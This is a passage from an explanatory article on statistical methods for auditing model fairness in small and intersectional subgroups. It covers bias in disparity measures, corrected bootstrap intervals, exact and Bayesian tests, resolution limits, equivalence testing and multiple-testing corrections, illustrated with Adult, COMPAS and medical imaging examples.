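Here σₖ is the standard error of group k's rate, so the bias is the average squared standard error. The derivation starts from the identity Σ(Yₖ − Ȳ)² = ΣYₖ² − KȲ². Noise raises the expected value of each Yₖ² by σₖ² and that of KȲ² by Σσₖ²/K, so the expected sum of squared deviations exceeds its true value by (1 − 1/K)Σσₖ². Dividing by K − 1, as in the usual definition of the variance, gives the formula.

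The formula assumes that the groups' errors are uncorrelated, which is reasonable for cells but not for overlapping subgroups such as women and women over 80. It also assumes that each group's observed rate is right on average. *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data* (2025) warns that common classification metrics can be biased in small samples.

In the example with 100 groups, the true variance is zero and the expected observed variance is 0.2 × 0.8/50 = 0.0032, a standard deviation of 5.7 points. The bias matters less when the disparities are large. If the true rates were evenly spaced from 10% to 90%, the true variance would be 0.055 and noise would add about 0.004, or 7%.

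Lum and colleagues tested six summary measures of disparity by simulation. They divided 5,000 people equally among 5 to 150 groups, spaced the true rates evenly between a lower limit and 90%, and ran 1,000 simulations for each setting. Every measure overstated the true disparity, and the bias grew with the number of groups. Lum and colleagues warn that an exaggerated disparity could lead developers to give up accuracy for everyone to fix a problem that is small or doesn't exist.

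### Why the ordinary bootstrap fails

Because the bias in the variance is known, an auditor can subtract an estimate of it:

corrected variance = observed variance − (1/K) Σ Yₖ(1 − Yₖ)/nₖ

William Cochran introduced this estimator in 1954, and researchers who combine results from many studies have long used it to measure how much the studies truly differ. In Lum and colleagues' simulations, its estimates centred on the true variance.

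The auditor also needs an interval around the estimate, and the bootstrap is a common way to get one. The auditor draws a new sample of nₖ people from each group's records, with replacement, so some people appear several times and others not at all. The auditor recalculates the variance for many such samples and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This procedure gives badly wrong intervals for the variance across groups. The observed rates already differ from the true rates because of sampling noise, and resampling from them adds a second layer of noise. In the example with 100 equal groups, the first layer gives a variance of about 0.0032 and the second adds nearly as much, for a total of 0.0063. Cochran's correction removes only one layer, so the corrected bootstrap results centre on about 0.0033. A typical interval runs from roughly 0.002 to 0.005, which excludes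 the true value of zero.

Lum and colleagues solve this by working out how much noise the two layers add together. Write Y* for a group's rate in the resampled data. The variance of Y* is the average variance that resampling adds, plus the variance of the observed rate Y:

Var(Y*) = E[Y(1 − Y)/n] + Var(Y)

The second term is μ(1 − μ)/n. The first is slightly smaller, at μ(1 − μ)/n − μ(1 − μ)/n², because Y(1 − Y) tends to underestimate μ(1 − μ). Adding them gives

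Var(Y*) = μ(1 − μ)(2/n − 1/n²)

The auditor doesn't know μ, so uses Y* in its place. In each bootstrap sample, the double-corrected estimate is the variance of the resampled rates minus the average of Y*(1 − Y*)(2/n − 1/n²) across groups. The interval is the middle 95% of these estimates.

To test the intervals, Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. The true rates were either all 80% or evenly spaced from 10% to 90%. This is how often the 95% intervals contained the true variance in 1,000 simulations:

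| Group sizes | True rates | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal | Equal | 0.0% | 0.0% | 99.3% |
| Equal | Unequal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the model treated all groups equally, intervals from the first two methods never included the true disparity of zero. The double-corrected intervals contained the true disparity close to 95% of the time when the groups' true rates differed, and somewhat more often when the rates were equal.

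These simulations had no group smaller than 10, and the method works less well below that size. Using Y* in place of μ shrinks the correction to (1 − 1/n)² of its proper size on average. This makes it 4% too small for a group of 50, 19% too small for a group of 10 and 36% too small for a group of 5. A group of one always has an observed rate of 0% or 100%, so the method estimates its noise as zero and subtracts nothing, even though groups of this size have the noisiest rates.

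### Results on the Adult data

Lum and colleagues applied the method to an income model that was trained on the Adult data and had an overall accuracy of 87.3%. They calculated intervals for the variance of the selection rate, false positive rate and true positive rate across five racial groups, eight age bands and the 40 combinations of race and age.

The correction mattered most for the true positive rate. The uncorrected intervals excluded zero for both race and age, so an auditor would have reported a clear disparity. After the double correction, the intervals included zero and the apparent disparities were no longer statistically significant.

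This doesn't show that the model has equal true positive rates across groups. If a quarter of each group earned over $50,000, the true positive rates for American Indian and Eskimo people and for people over 85 would be based on only about 33 and 4 people. The variance weights these groups equally with much larger ones, so noise in their rates can obscure a real gap between two large groups. An auditor concerned about a particular pair of groups should compare them directly. The result for the 40 combinations is even less reliable, because many of those groups have only one member.

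### Comparing the largest gap with chance

Many auditors prefer the max-min difference because it is easier to understand than a variance. Its bias has no equally simple formula, but an auditor can work out how large a difference chance alone would produce.

In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) estimated the gap between groups to expect by chance for 117 models that detect findings such as pneumonia in chest X-rays. They resampled patients 1,000 times. Each time, they subtracted each group's original value from its resampled value, then subtracted the lowest result from the highest to get a gap. Subtracting the original values removes any real difference between the groups and the noise in the original sample, leaving only the noise from resampling. The average gap across the resamples is the gap to expect by chance.

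Within each of two hospitals' datasets, they compared racial groups on false positive rate and on AUROC, the probability that a model scores a random image with the finding higher than a random image without it.

| Dataset | Measure | Median observed gap | Median gap expected by chance | Models with a significant gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | AUROC | 0.060 | 0.046 | 0 of 117 |
| MIMIC-CXR | False positive rate | 0.118 | 0.038 | 107 of 117 |
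| CheXpert | AUROC | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0 of 117 |
| CheXpert | False positive rate | 0.059 | 0.029 | 54 of 117 |

Chance would produce most of an AUROC gap of 0.060, whereas the gaps in false positive rates are two to three times what chance would produce. Lotfinia and colleagues stress that the AUROC results are not evidence of equal performance. In MIMIC-CXR, an AUROC gap typically had to exceed about 0.082 to be significant, even before correcting for the number of models tested.

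Lotfinia and colleagues also applied a simpler version of the test to nine published studies of medical imaging. Only 1 of 34 AUROC gaps was significant, compared with 36 of 49 gaps in sensitivity (the true positive rate) or false positive rate. This version needs only the reported rates and group sizes, but it treats every image as independent, even though many patients have several. When they shuffled race labels among patients in their own data, so that any gap was due to chance, this version flagged 52% of the false positive rate gaps as significant. Resampling whole patients reduced that to 5%. Of the 21 gaps in error rates from published chest X-ray studies, 16 remained significant after they adjusted for repeated images.

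The chance baseline must use the same number of groups as the observed gap. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) report getting this wrong in an earlier draft of *AgentFairBench*. They gave language models identical job, loan and medical profiles under six kinds of name, one for each combination of three racial groups and two genders. They compared the range of the six scores with the difference between two runs on the same input. The ratio was about 2.4, which they interpreted as substantial disparity. But the range of six normally distributed values is on average 2.25 times the difference between two, so noise alone explains nearly all of that ratio. When the baseline also used six scores, the median ratio was 0.88.

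Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves each application at random with 10% probability, two copies of an application get different decisions 18% of the time. With six copies, at least two get different decisions 47% of the time.

Subtracting the chance gap from the observed gap can understate the true disparity. If one group is truly far ahead of the rest and another far behind, noise rarely changes which groups are highest and lowest, so the observed gap has little bias to remove. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* proposes a different correction for individual subgroups, called significant excess, which counts only the distance from zero to the nearer limit of the gap's confidence interval. A gap with an interval of 3 to 15 points counts as 3, and a gap whose interval includes zero counts as 0. This correction is cautious and will understate many real gaps, especially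 in small groups.

### The worst group is often partly unlucky

The group with the lowest observed rate usually has both a low true rate and bad luck in the sample. The bad luck is unlikely to recur in a fresh sample, so the group's gap tends to shrink. In the example with 100 equal groups, the worst group's observed accuracy would average 65%, but its expected accuracy on new data would be 80%.

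If the groups truly differ, only part of an observed gap is noise. Suppose the true rates are normally distributed around 80% with a standard deviation of 5 points, and each group's observed rate has a standard error of 5.7 points. On average, 5²/(5² + 5.7²), or about 44%, of a group's observed gap from 80% is real. A group observed at 65% would have an expected true rate of about 73%.

*Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) explains that a subgroup chosen for its extreme result has an estimate biased towards the extreme. Researchers who look for unusual subgroups in clinical trials call this the winner's curse. An ordinary confidence interval around that estimate contains the true value less often than it should. With ten equal groups, the usual 95% interval for the worst-looking one would contain its true rate only about 78% of the time, and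 with 100 groups about 8% of the time. Intervals designed to hold for every group at once, covered in a later section, avoid this problem. An auditor can also pick the worst group using one part of the data and measure its gap using the rest.

When a developer tries to fix the model for the worst group and retests it on new data, the gap will probably shrink even if the fix has no effect. The developer therefore needs to test the old and new versions on the same fresh sample.

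### Limits of the variance

Even an accurate estimate of the variance doesn't show which groups are harmed. The variance is 0.009 whether nine groups have an accuracy of 80% and one has 50%, or nine have 50% and one has 80%. The auditor has to look at the individual rates to distinguish these cases. Lum and colleagues add that a small measured disparity doesn't guarantee a fair system, since the auditor may have chosen the wrong groups.

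A measure of spread can also miss a small but consistent difference. In four of Morla and colleagues' hiring tests, the spread of scores was no larger than noise would produce, but a statistical test that tracked each group's average across profiles found a significant effect. Names suggesting white men received the lowest average scores. The effect was small, at 0.16 to 0.31 standard deviations of the noise between repeated runs.

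The corrected variance can be negative when the groups happen to look more alike than chance would predict. Lum and colleagues follow the usual convention and replace negative estimates with zero, which brings back some upward bias because it removes the errors below zero and keeps those above. With no true disparity and ten groups of 500 each, the average estimate after this step is about 18% of the original bias. With 100 groups of 50, it is about 6%. Auditors who average results over many models or datasets should therefore keep the negative values.

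## Testing a single small subgroup

To judge how a model treats one group, an auditor needs an interval or a test for that group's rate. The usual formula is unreliable when the group is small.

### Where the usual interval fails

Suppose a model makes no errors on the six Hispanic women over 80 in the diabetes data. The observed error rate is 0%, so the estimated standard error is √(0 × 1/6) = 0, and the usual 95% interval runs from 0% to 0%. That interval is too narrow, because a model with a true error rate of 30% would make no errors on six people about 12% of the time.

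The usual interval, which statisticians call the Wald interval, also fails in less extreme cases. If the true error rate is 5%, a sample of 30 people contains no errors 21% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to a single point at zero. Overall, the interval contains the true rate in only about 78% of samples. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, showed that this percentage, known as the interval's coverage, is erratic. They warn that common textbook rules for when the interval is safe cannot be trusted.

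In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) measured the coverage of confidence intervals in simulated tests of language models with 3, 10, 30 or 100 questions. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal approximation in large samples. Even with 100 questions, the 95% Wald intervals contained the model's true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95%.

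A test that uses the same standard error can produce false alarms. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* compared the Wald statistic, which is the gap divided by its estimated standard error, with a likelihood-ratio statistic, which doesn't need that estimate. The Wald statistic was at least 37 times as large as the likelihood-ratio statistic for about a tenth of the Adult subgroups with fewer than ten positive cases. In these subgroups, the model gave nearly everyone the same decision, so the estimated standard error was close to zero.

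### Better intervals and exact tests

Other methods give more sensible results for no errors among six people:

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Wald | 0% to 0% |
| Wilson | 0% to 39.0% |
| Exact, two-sided | 0% to 45.9% |
| Exact, upper limit only | 0% to 39.3% |
| Bayesian, flat prior | 0.4% to 41.0% |

The Wilson interval keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of the observed rate. It includes a candidate if the observed rate is within 1.96 of that candidate's standard errors. For six people with an observed rate of 0%, the upper limit is 39%, because a true rate of 39% would give a standard error of 19.9 points, putting the observed rate 1.96 standard errors away.

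The exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval uses binomial probabilities. Its upper limit of 45.9% is the true error rate at which six people would produce no errors 2.5% of the time. An auditor who needs only an upper limit can use 5% instead, which lowers the limit to 39.3%.

For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a flat prior had close to the right coverage even in the smallest samples, while exact intervals were wider than necessary. Wilson is therefore a good default for reporting a group's rate. The exact method suits audits that must guarantee at least the stated confidence, such as a check against a contractual limit on errors.

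An auditor can compare a small group with a very large one by treating the large group's rate as known and running an exact binomial test against it. If both groups are small, Fisher's exact test is more suitable. It holds the group sizes and the total number of people selected fixed, then calculates the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if selection were unrelated to group.

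In the hospital example, the model referred 5 of the 10 patients who returned in group B and 56 of the 80 who returned in group A. If chance alone had distributed the 61 referrals among these 90 patients, a split at least this improbable would occur 28% of the time (p = 0.28).

Fisher's test is conservative here because small counts allow only a few possible results. The result would be significant only if three or fewer of group B's ten patients, or all ten, had been among the 61 referred. If the model is fair, chance produces one of those results 2.7% of the time, so the real false alarm rate is about half the nominal 5%. This stricter threshold also makes the test miss more real gaps.

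All these methods assume cases are independent. Bowyer and colleagues also simulated clustered questions, such as several about the same passage of text. Only a Bayesian model that accounted for the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size. Repeated visits by the same patient create the same problem in a hospital audit, and switching from Wald to Wilson intervals doesn't fix it.

### The size-adaptive test

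Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, combine a Wald test for large groups with a Bayesian test for small ones. The auditor counts the people the model selected and rejected inside the group, and does the same for everyone else. The test then has four steps:

1. Calculate the gap, which is the group's selection rate minus the rate for everyone else.
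2. If all four counts are at least 30, calculate a Wald interval for the gap.
3. If any count is below 30, calculate a Bayesian credible interval instead. This is a range that holds 95% of the probability, given a prior and the data.
4. Flag the group if the interval excludes zero.

The Wald interval rests on a central limit theorem for the gap. As the total sample size n grows, the distribution of

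√n × (observed gap − true gap)/σ

approaches a standard normal distribution. The four counts, divided by n, are averages over independent people, so they are approximately normal in large samples. The gap is a smooth function of these shares, so it is approximately normal too. Its standard error, σ/√n, works out as the formula used for the hospital example. Ferrara and colleagues prove the theorem for any smooth function of such shares, which extends the test to gaps in true positive rates and ratios of selection rates.

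For small groups, the test starts from a flat prior, which treats every division of the population among the four categories as equally likely. The counts follow a multinomial distribution, so combining them with the prior gives a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of shares that add up to one. Its parameters are the four counts, each increased by one. A computer draws many sets of shares from this distribution and calculates the gap for each. The credible interval is the range left after dropping the lowest and highest 2.5% of these gaps.

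The flat prior has the same effect as adding one imaginary selected person and one imaginary rejected person to each group. If the model selects none of six people, the group's estimated selection rate is 1/8 (12.5%), with a credible interval of 0.4% to 41%. If the model selects 20% of everyone else, the interval for the gap runs from about −20 to +21 percentage points, so the test doesn't flag the group, whereas a Wald test would.

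The switch depends on the smallest count, not the size of the group, so a group of 1,000 people with 20 selected gets the Bayesian test. The exact switching point makes little difference. Across all subgroups and data splits in the Adult experiment, the test flagged 1,159 gaps with the switch at 1, 1,118 at 5, and between 1,096 and 1,098 at every setting from 10 to 1,000. An auditor could therefore use the Bayesian version throughout. These totals include no correction for testing many groups, which the next section covers.

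### What the experiments found

Ferrara and colleagues trained models on the COMPAS and Adult data, using 20 random splits with two-thirds of the records for training and the rest for testing. For every subgroup, they compared their test with a common rule that flags any gap above 10 points.

In one small COMPAS subgroup, the fixed rule would have flagged unfairness, but the new test did not because the intervals were so wide. In another, the fixed rule flagged the group in roughly half of the splits, so its result depended on which records were in the test set. The new test never flagged that group. For a larger COMPAS subgroup, the fixed rule was again inconsistent, while the new test flagged a gap every time.

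The fixed rule can also miss gaps. In one subgroup of the Adult dataset, the gap was below 10 points but the sample was big enough to rule out chance, so only the new test flagged it. In another Adult subgroup, however, the new test's verdict changed between splits, as did the fixed rule's.

Consistency across splits is limited evidence that the verdicts are correct. Nobody knows the true gaps in these datasets, and a test with no power would also give the same verdict every time. The experiments show that a fixed threshold produces arbitrary results in small groups, but not how many real gaps the new test misses.

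The appendix compares intervals for four Adult subgroups, in percentage points:

| Subgroup | People | Wald | Bootstrap | Bayesian, flat prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18 of "other" race | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to +48.8 |
| Asian and Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to +4.1 | −20.3 to +7.3 | −17.6 to +17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.8 to −11.8 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
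| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −13.0 to −9.8 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

The Wald method would present a gap of about 20 points as precisely measured, even though it is based on only two teenagers, neither of whom the model predicted would earn over $50,000. Bootstrapping doesn't help, because every resample of these two people also contains no one predicted to earn over $50,000. With 210 people, the three methods nearly agree.

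Ferrara and colleagues also tried priors based on the training data, at four strengths. For the two girls, these narrowed the interval, lowering its upper limit from +48.8 points to between 0.0 and +3.7. With the strongest prior, the interval ended almost exactly at zero, and the test nearly flagged a group of two. However, the training labels record what people in each group actually earned, so these priors build the existing income gap into an audit of the model.

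### The resolution limit

Some groups are too small for even the most extreme result to be significant. Ferrara and colleagues calculated how many people in a group a model would have to reject before their test found a disadvantage. In a group of 10, it takes 6 rejections if the model rejects 30% of people overall, 8 if it rejects 40%, and 9 if it rejects half. If the model rejects 90% overall, the test can't find a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if the model rejects everyone in it.

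The figure of 35 follows from the flat prior. If a model rejects all n members of a group, the credible interval for the group's rejection rate starts at 0.025^(1/(n + 1)). This lower limit first exceeds 90% when n is 35.

An exact one-sided test needs only 29 members, because 29 rejections in a row would occur with probability 0.9²⁹, or about 0.047, if the group's true rejection rate were also 90%. Most of the difference from the Bayesian test comes from testing in one direction. An exact two-sided test with 2.5% on each side needs 36 members, slightly more than the Bayesian test. A one-sided test is reasonable if the auditor decided before seeing the data to look only for disadvantage.

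The limit rises steeply as selection becomes rarer. These are the smallest groups in which rejecting everyone would be significant, treating the rejection rate for everyone else as known:

| Rejection rate for everyone else | Size-adaptive test | Exact one-sided test |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 16 | 14 |
| 90% | 35 | 29 |
| 95% | 71 | 59 |
| 99% | 367 | 299 |

A quarter of the cells in the diabetes data have fewer than 10 patients. If a programme selected one patient in five, neither test could detect that it had excluded everyone in one of those cells.

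The minimum group size is much lower for detecting that a group is favoured. If a model rejects 90% of people, it would select both members of a group of two by chance only 1% of the time, so an exact test can flag the group. The credible interval with a flat prior flags even a group of one if the model selects that person, which would happen 10% of the time under equal treatment, twice the intended false alarm rate. The interval is miscalibrated here because the flat prior pulls the estimate towards 50% when the typical selection rate is 10%, although the abstract describes the intervals as calibrated for any sample size. Auditors of highly selective systems should use an exact test for the smallest groups or choose a prior closer to the overall selection rate.

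### How many people a test needs

A test on a group that is just large enough to produce a significant result will often miss a real disparity. Suppose a model has a 97% chance of rejecting each member of a group of 35 and a 90% chance of rejecting anyone else, so the group's members are less than a third as likely to be selected. The test would flag this disparity only if the model rejected all 35, which would happen about 34% of the time.

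*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* measured power in simulated data with a true positive rate of 85% in a large reference group and 70% in several smaller groups. A likelihood-ratio test detected the 15-point gap in about 9% of groups designed to have 5 positive cases, 52% of those with 30 and 95% of those with 120. In a related run, the test also flagged about 7% of the groups that had no gap, so a flag in a group with 5 positive cases is almost no evidence that the gap is real.

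An auditor can calculate the required sample size in advance. To compare a group with a known rate p, the approximate number of people is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/gap²

The 1.96 sets the two-sided significance level at 0.05, and the 0.84 sets the power at 80%. Detecting an error rate of 25% against a known 20% requires 7.85 × 0.16/0.0025, or about 502 people. A more precise calculation that accounts for the slightly larger variance at 25% gives 528.

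The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the gap, so the simple formula gives about 126 people for a 10-point gap. A test on six people can detect only very large differences. An exact two-sided test against a known 20% would need at least four errors to find a significant difference, so it would reach 80% power only if the true error rate were about 73%.

Proportional sampling requires a very large sample to include 502 people from a rare group. Hispanic women over 80 are 6 of the 5,000 patients in the diabetes data, so a sample with the same proportions would need about 418,000 patients to include 502 of them, or 440,000 to include the more precise figure of 528. If one patient in five returned to hospital, the auditor would need about five times as many people to test for a gap in true positive rates.

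An auditor can instead sample the rare group at a higher rate. If existing records identify its members, the auditor could check the outcomes of about 500 Hispanic women over 80 and ignore most of the other 417,500 patients. A single hospital may have too few of these women even if it checks every record. Pooling records from several hospitals can help if they use the same model in similar ways.

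Oversampling doesn't bias the group's own rate if the auditor chooses members at random, but it distorts the overall rate. Adding 496 women to the original six would raise their share of the sample from 0.12% to about 9%, so the auditor has to give each woman less weight when calculating rates for the whole population.

### When a gap is not significant

The main objection to testing small groups is that people read "not significant" as "fair". An organisation could then improve its audit results by collecting less data. The size-adaptive test reports either a violation or no statistically significant violation, and a group of six will nearly always get the second result.

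Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, give at least three possible explanations for a clean audit result: there is no disparity, the auditor examined the wrong features, or the group was too small for the test to detect a disparity. The output looks the same in each case. They audited synthetic health data covering 16 diseases and 15 attributes, such as income and housing. The number of significant results for an attribute had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the size of its gap. The correlation rose to 0.78 when they divided each gap by the smallest gap the audit could detect. A list of significant gaps therefore partly reflects where the auditor had enough data.

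*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends calling such groups "unresolved" and publishing each group's gap, interval and size, along with the power of the test or the smallest gap it could detect. For the six women with no errors, a report would give an upper limit of about 39% on the error rate instead of simply reporting no errors. Readers could then see that the audit hadn't ruled out an error rate well above the 20% for everyone else.

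An equivalence test makes fairness something the data have to demonstrate. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, adapt a method that drug regulators use to establish that two medicines have nearly the same effect. The null hypothesis is that the gap is at least as large as a tolerance the auditor sets in advance. There are three verdicts:

- The model passes if the whole 90% confidence interval is within the tolerance.
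- It fails if the whole interval is outside the tolerance.
- Otherwise, the verdict is "insufficient information".

The interval is 90% because the method combines two one-sided tests, one for each end of the tolerance, each with a 5% error rate. In the hospital example, the 90% interval for the gap in selection rates runs from about −20 to 0 points. With a tolerance of 5 points either way, the interval is only partly within the tolerance, so the audit has insufficient information. Huang and Hooker's rule also reverses the burden of proof, which a later section discusses.

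In large samples, equivalence tests also protect against flagging trivial gaps. As the sample grows, an ordinary test will eventually flag any gap that isn't exactly zero, while an equivalence test becomes more likely to pass a model whose gap is within the tolerance.

The result then depends heavily on the tolerance. Huang and Hooker tested car insurance quotes from 34 companies across 923 Illinois zip codes, 104 of which had a non-white majority. Quotes in those 104 areas were $34 to $158 a year higher than in white areas with comparable risk. All 34 companies failed, because the rule required them to meet both a limit on the price ratio and a limit of $18.51 on the difference. USAA Casualty would have passed with the ratio limit alone, since the interval for its ratio was entirely within that limit, but its estimated difference was $35.

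Small groups remain a problem. If the known rate is 20% and the tolerance is 5 points, a group needs at least 174 members for its 90% interval to fit within the tolerance, even when its observed rate is exactly 20%. For a model with no true gap to have an 80% chance of passing, the group needs about 550 people. The sample-size formula in Huang and Hooker gives about 400 because it considers only one end of the tolerance. With 400 people, such a model would pass only about 60% of the time.

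Most cells in an intersectional audit would therefore get a verdict of insufficient information. That is more accurate than a pass, but it doesn't help anyone decide whether to use the model. If an auditor suspects that a model harms a group too small to test, *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* suggests examining how the system makes decisions, including which features it uses, how group membership could affect them, and the organisation's documented practices. For example, a rule that automatically rejects applicants without a local credit history could exclude most of the recent immigrants from a particular country. An auditor could discover this by reading the rule, even if only three of those immigrants had applied.

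## Testing many subgroups at once

A test at the 5% level, such as the one Ferrara and colleagues propose, limits false alarms for one subgroup at a time. Suppose an auditor tests all 32 cells of the diabetes data, the model is perfectly fair, and the tests are independent. The auditor will flag 32 × 0.05 = 1.6 cells on average, and the chance of flagging at least one is 1 − 0.95³², or 81%.

Testing all 74 subgroups gives 3.7 false flags on average. These tests are not independent, because an unlucky sample of women over 80 also shifts the rates for women and for people over 80. The overlap doesn't change the average, but it makes false flags tend to occur together. The chance of at least one false flag is therefore between 81%, the figure for the cells alone, and 98%, the figure for 74 independent tests.

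Making more comparisons produces more false flags. Checking four rates in each cell takes 128 tests and gives 6.4 false flags on average. Comparing every cell with every other cell takes 496 tests and gives about 25. Exact tests would give somewhat lower numbers, since the smallest cells can rarely or never reach significance.

### Stricter thresholds

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 32 cells, the auditor flags a cell only if its p-value is at most 0.05/32, or about 0.0016. The chance of at least one false flag, called the family-wise error rate, can't exceed the sum of the chances for each test, which is at most 5%. This holds no matter how the subgroups overlap.

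Holm's version has the same guarantee and flags at least as many groups. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, where m is the number of tests, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* describes a content moderation audit that uses this method.

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate instead, which is the expected share of flagged subgroups that the auditor flagged wrongly. Tang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing*, set out the steps:

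1. Sort the m p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest rank k whose p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m.
3. Flag the k subgroups with the smallest p-values.

Here are the thresholds for ten invented p-values, of which the last three are 0.21, 0.48 and 0.77:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.0050 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.0056 | 0.010 |
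| 3 | 0.006 | 0.005 | 0.0063 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.021 | 0.005 | 0.0071 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.005 | 0.0083 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.038 | 0.005 | 0.0100 | 0.030 |
| 7 | 0.045 | 0.005 | 0.0125 | 0.035 |

Without a correction, the auditor would flag seven subgroups. Bonferroni flags two, Holm three and Benjamini-Hochberg five. The fourth-smallest p-value is above its own Benjamini-Hochberg threshold, but the procedure flags that subgroup because the fifth-smallest p-value meets its threshold.

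If none of the ten subgroups had a real gap, about 10 × 0.024 = 0.24 of them would have a p-value of 0.024 or less. The auditor found five, so the estimated share of false flags is 0.24/5, or 4.8%. Flagging the seven subgroups with the smallest p-values would raise the estimate to 0.45/7, or 6.4%, which is over the limit.

If the model is perfectly fair, every flag is false, so the share of false flags is 100% whenever anything is flagged. The procedure then limits the chance of any false flag to 5%, as Bonferroni does. It allows a higher chance only when some gaps are real.

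### What the corrections cost small groups

Testing at a stricter significance threshold requires a larger sample. Distinguishing a 25% error rate from a known rate of 20% with 80% power takes about 502 people if the auditor tests one group. With a Bonferroni correction, it takes about 1,030 people per group for 32 cells and about 1,150 for 74 subgroups. Most of the increase comes with the first few dozen tests.

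Correcting for multiple tests also raises the resolution limit. If a model rejects 80% of people, an exact one-sided test can flag a group as small as 14 when the model rejects everyone in it. After a Bonferroni correction for 32 cells, the group needs at least 29 members. Nearly half of the cells in the diabetes data have fewer than 25 patients, so at this rejection rate the corrected test could not flag them even if the model rejected every patient in them.

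Benjamini-Hochberg helps a small group only if other groups have gaps as well. If only one of 74 subgroups stands out, its p-value must be at most 0.05/74, as with Bonferroni. If 19 others have smaller p-values, the twentieth subgroup's p-value can be as high as 0.0135. But the 5% limit is an average over all the flags, and the weakest flags are the most likely to be wrong. The weakest flags will often belong to small groups, because large groups with real gaps produce very small p-values.

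Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, measured these effects in simulations. They divided 1,000 observations among 26 separate groups, about 38 in each, and tested whether each group's disparity exceeded a tolerance. With their more cautious test, Benjamini-Hochberg kept false flags at or below 5% when no group was over the tolerance. When every group was over the tolerance by a fifth of a standard deviation, the test flagged 12% of them. For an error rate near 20%, that excess would be about 8 percentage points. Power also depended on the other groups, as the thresholds imply. The test flagged 29% of groups that were over by a quarter of a standard deviation when all 26 groups were over by that much, but 19% when half were.

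Tang and colleagues also tried more sensitive tests, intended as early warnings. In the worst case, with every group exactly at the tolerance, the auditor would have wrongly flagged at least one group in 90% of audits, even using the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which assumes valid p-values and can't correct ones that are too small.

An auditor can recover a little statistical power by leaving out groups that are too small to test. Roy and colleagues choose their comparisons in advance, apply Benjamini-Hochberg at 5%, and mark groups below a minimum size instead of testing them. Dropping 8 of 32 cells raises the Bonferroni threshold from 0.0016 to 0.0021. Dropping cells is legitimate if the auditor chooses them by size alone, before looking at the gaps, and reports them as unresolved. The auditor can also loosen the significance level and accept more false alarms. *Overcoming the Resolution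 Limit* notes that a looser level protects smaller groups, although in model training, the setting it studies, this reduces accuracy somewhat.

### Certifying and flagging

Whether an auditor should control the family-wise error rate or the false discovery rate depends on the consequences of a mistake. In *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, Cherian and Candès (2024) separate two tasks. Certifying means giving each group a bound on its disparity, with a stated probability that all the bounds hold at once. Flagging means listing the groups whose disparity exceeds a tolerance, while limiting the expected share of false flags. They use the weaker guarantee, false discovery rate control, for flagging because a false flag, which leads to an unnecessary investigation, does less damage than a false certificate, which may end an investigation.

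When bounds hold for all groups simultaneously, an auditor can pick out any group after seeing the results, including the worst-looking one, and the guarantee still covers its bound. The simplest version is a Bonferroni interval, which for ten groups extends 2.81 standard errors on either side of the estimate instead of 1.96.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* uses "certify" in a different sense. Its procedure issues a certificate of fairness whenever a joint test fails to find a significant disparity, so an audit with very little data would usually produce one. In Cherian and Candès's scheme, as in an equivalence test, a certificate requires evidence that the disparity is acceptably small.

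A claim about all groups at once does not always need a correction for multiple testing. Himmelreich and colleagues describe a test that passes a model only if the lower confidence limit for every group's performance is above a minimum, and they explicitly ignore multiple testing. Even without a correction, a model with a group truly below the minimum passes at most 5% of the time, because it can pass only if that group's test is wrong. However, the test has low power when there are many groups. If each of 32 independent groups has an 80% chance of passing, a good model passes 0.08% of the time. Their opposite test, which passes a model unless some group is significantly below the minimum, does need a correction. With 32 independent groups exactly at the minimum, it would fail the model 81% of the time.

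### Bounds for every group

Bonferroni is overly conservative when subgroups overlap, because it treats 74 related tests as if they were separate. Cherian and Candès use the bootstrap to account for the overlap. They define a group's disparity as its average on some measure, such as the error rate, minus a target, such as the population-wide rate.

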